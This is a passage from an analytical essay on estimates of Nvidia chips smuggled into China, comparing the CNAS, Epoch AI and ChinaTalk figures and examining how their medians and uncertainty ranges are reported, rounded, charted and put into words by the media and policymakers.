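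Much of the disagreement is about what to compare smuggling with. If Chinese companies would have legally bought 3 million H100e by the end of 2025 without controls, then the controls blocked about 2.5 million, since the companies legally bought only about 460,000. In that case, by Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggling recovered 26% of what was blocked. It is reasonable to call this significant while also pointing out that the controls still kept out almost three-quarters. There is only about a 10% chance that smuggling recovered more than half.

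The 3 million figure is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. If Chinese companies would have bought only 1.5 million, the median estimate is that smuggling recovered 63%, with a 68% chance that it recovered more than half. A better estimate of what China would have bought could therefore help settle the argument as much as a better estimate of smuggling.

Whether the controls are working also depends on their purpose. CNAS describes military and intelligence projects as the intended targets. Many such projects would need only hundreds or thousands of chips, far fewer than even the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. If the aim is instead to keep China's total compute well below America's, the controls could be working even at the top of the interval, since 1.6 million H100e is only 8% of the world total.

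A national total also can't show whether one company has enough smuggled chips in one place to train a leading model. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and it isn't clear how well other engineers could service it.

The total also doesn't determine what governments should do. People could see 660,000 H100e as a reason to spend more on enforcement or to sell the chips legally, depending on whether they think enforcement can work. According to Engadget, Nvidia says Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle Nvidia hardware. That claim is hard to reconcile with any part of Epoch AI's range, although demand for smuggled chips could fall as Huawei's chips improve.

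For some policies, rented chips are a larger source of uncertainty than smuggled ones. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's compute, and the share is 52% using ChinaTalk's medians. About two-thirds of that compute is rented. An official trying to limit what Chinese developers can use would therefore probably learn more from cloud companies' customer records than from an exact count of smuggled chips.

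## Reporting a wide range to readers and policymakers

Most people who hear about chip smuggling never open the CNAS paper or Epoch AI's report. They read one sentence about it in a news story, on an advocacy page or in a letter to an official, and that sentence often omits or changes the range. Estimators can help by publishing a result that is easy to repeat correctly.

### What to state

The full result of an estimate fits in a short paragraph. Readers need to know:

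- the quantity, its unit and its date
- the median, the interval and the interval's probability level
- the two or three assumptions that affect the result most
- what the estimate leaves out
- what evidence would change it

Epoch AI's report does well by this standard. It puts the median and the interval at the top and identifies undetected smuggling as a major source of uncertainty. It excludes computing power that Chinese customers use abroad and diversion attempts known to have failed. It has much less on what evidence would change the estimate. It also misdates ChinaTalk's estimate to April 2025 instead of April 2026. A reader who relied on that date would think ChinaTalk had forecast most of 2025's smuggling rather than estimated it afterwards.

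CNAS describes its range more vaguely. Its paper gives a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, but its summary gives the range as "anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips", with no probability level. The CNAS press release, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), describes the range the same way. Three other versions of the range are in circulation.

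| Where the range appears | Chips smuggled in 2024 |
|---|---|
| CNAS, summary | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, text | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, implied by its cumulative range | 17,500 to 780,000 |
| Epoch AI, comparison table | 17,000 to 772,000 |

The last three are the same interval. Epoch AI rounded it in the text, and ChinaTalk's slightly different endpoints probably come from rerunning the simulation with new random draws. With 10,000 draws, for example, each endpoint would typically be off by about 2%.

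The CNAS wording gives a different range from the other three versions. It starts at 10,000 chips, which is about the 1st percentile of the distribution behind those versions. It ends at "several hundred thousand," which could mean 300,000 (about the 75th percentile) or 700,000 (about the 92nd). The range therefore starts well below the 90% interval and ends below its top.

A small change of wording can also make a range wrong. According to the paper, smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024 if the true number of smuggled chips is "within this distribution". On its website, CNAS gives the same range but says it applies if the true number is "close to the median", where the share would be about 10%. If we vary the number of smuggled chips from 17,000 to 772,000 and hold China's other sources of compute fixed, the share runs from 1% to 38%, so nearly all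 of the published range comes from numbers far from the median.

### Rounding, charts and code

Two significant figures are enough for estimates this uncertain. Epoch AI's table gives 663,000 H100e, with an interval of 294,000 to 1,593,000, and its text rounds these to 660,000, 290,000 and 1.6 million, changing each by no more than 1.4%. Rounding to one significant figure can change a number much more, especially if it begins with 1. For example, 140,000 would become 100,000, a drop of 29%.

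Charts of wide ranges usually need a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. The median of the CNAS estimate sits near the middle of its interval on a log axis but only 16% of the way along it on an ordinary axis, which makes high values look much more likely than low ones.

Many readers misread log axes, though. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences* (2020), Alessandro Romano and three colleagues showed people graphs of COVID-19 deaths. Only 41% of those who saw a log scale answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with 84% of those who saw a linear scale. A chart of smuggling estimates should therefore label the median and both ends of the interval with numbers.

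Published code lets readers check what the text leaves unclear. CNAS put its model online as a notebook that anyone can run with different inputs. Readers would need the code to be certain which of Epoch AI's two detection-rate ranges produced its published interval.

Estimators should also publish their corrections. In April 2026, Epoch AI explained in the changelog of its chip-ownership database that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. That error was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled compute, but anyone who had copied the old total could see what had changed and by how much.

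Changes to an earlier estimate should be reported the same way. In an earlier article, Epoch AI wrote that "tens of thousands" of high-performance Nvidia chips had probably been smuggled into China in 2024. Its later model gives only about an 18% chance that the number was below 100,000.

### How the headline figures spread

Eleven documents by outsiders that cite the CNAS or Epoch AI estimate show how much detail is lost when others report it. The table counts the details each document includes in the passage that cites the estimate.

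| Estimate | Documents | Median only | Interval only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 140,000 chips | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Epoch AI, 660,000 H100e | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the eleven documents kept some form of the interval. Epoch AI's interval was kept more often, perhaps because Epoch AI gives both ends as numbers in its first sentence, while "several hundred thousand" is awkward to repeat. But eleven documents are too few to be sure.

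Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, from a Spanish-language technology site, is the only document here that gives both the median and the 90% interval. It also explains that H100 equivalents are not a count of chips and mentions what the estimate excludes.

People may use a median in further calculations without accounting for its range if the range isn't reported with it. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports the figure of 140,000 and presents the Institute for Progress's assumption that smugglers will take 276,000 chips in 2026 as following from it. If the second number does depend on the first, it should have an interval of roughly 34,000 to 1.5 million.

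The Center for AI Safety Action Fund repeats the 140,000 figure without a range in its endorsement of the Chip Security Act and on a second page. The remaining document with only the median is a machine-generated wiki entry, Longterm Wiki's *Semiconductor Industry Association — Estimated Chip Diversion* (2026). It lists the CNAS figure under the wrong organisation and labels it "confirmed 95%". The label refers to an automated check that CNAS had published the number, but a reader could easily think it means the number has a 95% chance of being right.

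Leaving out the median does less harm, but it still misleads. Readers who see only "290,000 to 1.6 million" may assume that the best guess is the midpoint, 945,000, which is 43% above Epoch AI's median. The blog post *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) and The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) both leave out the median. The Blaze also reports H100 equivalents as "advanced Nvidia GPUs", although the top of Epoch AI's interval is only about 1.1 million when measured in chips.

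The Blaze adds that the estimate is "further backed up" by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who found signs in several Chinese AI models of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. His finding is evidence that Chinese developers have used Blackwells, but it doesn't show how many of the chips smugglers brought into China. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the chips could have been in a data centre abroad.

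Fernholz credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 but gives no range. That is almost twice the upper end of the April 2026 interval for the number of chips. Fernholz also doesn't date the estimate or name a report, so readers can't tell whether Epoch AI had revised its estimate or was measuring something different.

Two documents report the estimates as shares but leave out the low end of the range. GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology, writes that "up to 30%" of China's AI inference and "up to 40%" of its training capabilities rely on smuggled chips. These are the upper ends of CNAS's ranges, which describe the compute China acquired in 2024, not its total compute. Tom's Hardware writes that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's compute, "and possibly most", while Epoch AI's full interval corresponds to roughly 20% to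 57%.

Congress has received both ranges and false precision. A letter from the Office of Rep. Amo about sales of Nvidia's H200 keeps the CNAS range, as does the news site Quartz. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on how China acquires AI technology lists individual cases but gives no figure for the total. It also states the maximum for one case as fact, describing the Supermicro defendants as indicted for diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, although prosecutors explicitly put only $510 million of them there.

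The SemiAnalysis estimate changed even faster. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the firm's 1.5 gigawatts to between 1.5 and 2.14 million chips, but its headline gave the figure as "up to 1.5 million", turning the lower end into a maximum. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* then referred to "the mass smuggling of 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs" without qualifying the number.

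Small percentages can make large quantities look negligible. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Nvidia spokesperson calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", at less than half of one per cent "in recent court cases". The spokesperson doesn't say what the percentage is a share of, but also mentions "tens of millions" of GPUs in approved countries. Half a per cent of 20 million GPUs would be 100,000. Court cases also cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found.

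### How readers respond to ranges

Writers may drop ranges because readers prefer precise answers, even wrong ones. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to compare two estimates of what the US government had spent on education in 1987: $18 billion to $20 billion, and $20 billion to $40 billion. Although participants knew the correct answer was $22.5 billion, about 80% preferred the narrower estimate, which doesn't contain it.

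Yaniv and Foster explained such choices as a trade-off between error and width. In a simple version of their model, people prefer the estimate with the lower value of

|true value − midpoint| / width + a × ln(width)

where a measures how much they dislike wide ranges. In the education example, people prefer the narrow range if a is above about 0.6. Now suppose that the true total of smuggled compute is 700,000 H100e, and that a rival to Epoch AI had published a range of 600,000 to 650,000. People would prefer the rival's range if a is above only about 0.4, so anyone who chose the wrong education estimate should choose the wrong smuggling estimate too.

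This preference is partly reasonable, because people ask for estimates to learn something, and they learn very little from a range wide enough to include almost anything. But the preference also gives advisers a reason to publish intervals that are too narrow.

Including a range seems to reduce readers' trust only slightly. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read about topics such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw the statement noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and the source only slightly less. Most of the decrease came from verbal statements that the figure was uncertain, not from numerical ranges.

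That result supports printing the interval instead of writing that "the true number may be higher or lower". It may not fully apply to smuggling estimates, because official statistics on such topics have ranges much narrower than a factor of five, and readers might react differently to one as wide as CNAS's.

Policymakers may also decide more carefully when given probabilities as numbers rather than words. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with either verbal or numerical probabilities. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. This is some evidence against the common worry that numbers make officials overconfident in an analysis.

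### Matching words to numbers

CNAS's model gives a 60% chance that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. That fits CNAS's phrase "more likely than not" but is too low for "strongly suggests". A 90% chance would require a median of about 420,000 chips instead of 140,000, if the distribution kept the same width. CNAS may have meant that some of its evidence, such as China's history of smuggling, supports a high number but isn't in the model. In that case, the model's median is too low.

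In its conclusion, by contrast, CNAS understates the probability. It says that "tens or even hundreds of thousands" of chips "likely" reached China, but its model gives about a 95% chance that the number is between 10,000 and 1 million. The paper uses stronger language than this for a claim with a 60% chance.

Epoch AI describes a total above 300,000 H100e as "likely" in its key takeaways and "almost certain" further down. Its combined distribution gives a probability of about 94%, and its diversion estimate alone gives about 80%.

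Intelligence analysts have known for decades that people can use the same phrase to mean very different odds. In 1951, US analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

US intelligence agencies now use a standard scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own.

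| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

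The IPCC also uses "more likely than not" for anything above 50% and "extremely likely" for 95% or more. Its categories overlap, while those in ICD 203 share only their endpoints. A 97% chance is therefore "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" on the IPCC scale, though authors normally choose the strongest term that applies.

The 60% chance in CNAS's claim is "likely" under ICD 203 but only "more likely than not" or "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. Epoch AI's 94% is "very likely" on both scales, just below the ICD 203 threshold for "almost certain". Its diversion estimate, at 80%, would be "likely" on the IPCC scale and on the border between "likely" and "very likely" under ICD 203.

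A scale of probability terms doesn't help much if readers have to look it up. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. Without any guide, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after each term raised this to 66%, but putting it in a linked table or a pop-up made little difference. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues found similar results for the IPCC's terms in 24 countries. Readers tended to place the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding numbers beside the words brought their interpretations nearer to the intended meanings.

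If an estimator has calculated a probability, as CNAS and Epoch AI have, reporting that number is simpler. "About 60%" is shorter and more informative than "likely (55–80%)".

### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's likelihood. Authors judge how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees, then choose one of five confidence levels from "very low" to "very high". These levels aren't probabilities. If the authors give a likelihood without a confidence level, readers can normally assume confidence is at least high.

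Stating a confidence level for each claim would be useful for smuggling estimates. The estimated 76% chance that smuggled compute exceeded legal imports warrants only low or medium confidence, because it depends on a guessed detection rate. The claim that smuggling exceeded 100,000 H100e warrants high confidence, because it is based mostly on known cases.

One objection to reporting a confidence level alongside a probability is that the probability should already include doubts about the evidence. If Epoch AI doubts its detection rate, it should widen the range for that rate until the final probability reflects the doubt. Even then, a confidence level can give readers extra information. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and further study won't change that. Someone who knows nothing about a court case might also give a 50% chance of conviction, but could move to 90% after reading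 the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser have argued that analysts should use confidence levels to convey how much their probabilities could shift with new information.

Readers can easily confuse likelihood with confidence. The US intelligence standard ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, while the IPCC routinely does so. The intelligence rule seems safer for a general audience. An estimator could write that there is a 76% chance that smuggling exceeded legal imports, then say in a second sentence that better evidence on the detection rate could change this figure a lot.

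### One estimate, reported well and badly

A good summary of Epoch AI's estimate might read:

Using a model published in April 2026, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents of AI computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The number of actual chips was probably lower, at around 470,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling has been discovered or how much dealers in China sell. The estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese companies bought legally or rent abroad. It would fall to roughly 560,000 if there were proof that none of the chips missing from the cloud company Megaspeed went to China.

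A bad one might read:

> A new study has confirmed that smugglers took up to 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips into China last year. Smuggled chips now make up most of the country's AI computing power, and because most smuggling goes undetected, the real number is almost certainly higher.

The bad version is shorter and sounds more certain, but modeling can't confirm a total. The 1.6 million figure is the top of an interval, measures computing power rather than the number of chips, and covers more than one year. Smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute only if the true total were near 1.6 million. Epoch AI's interval already allows for undetected smuggling, so the last claim counts it twice. The interval leaves only a 5% chance that the total is above 1.6 million.
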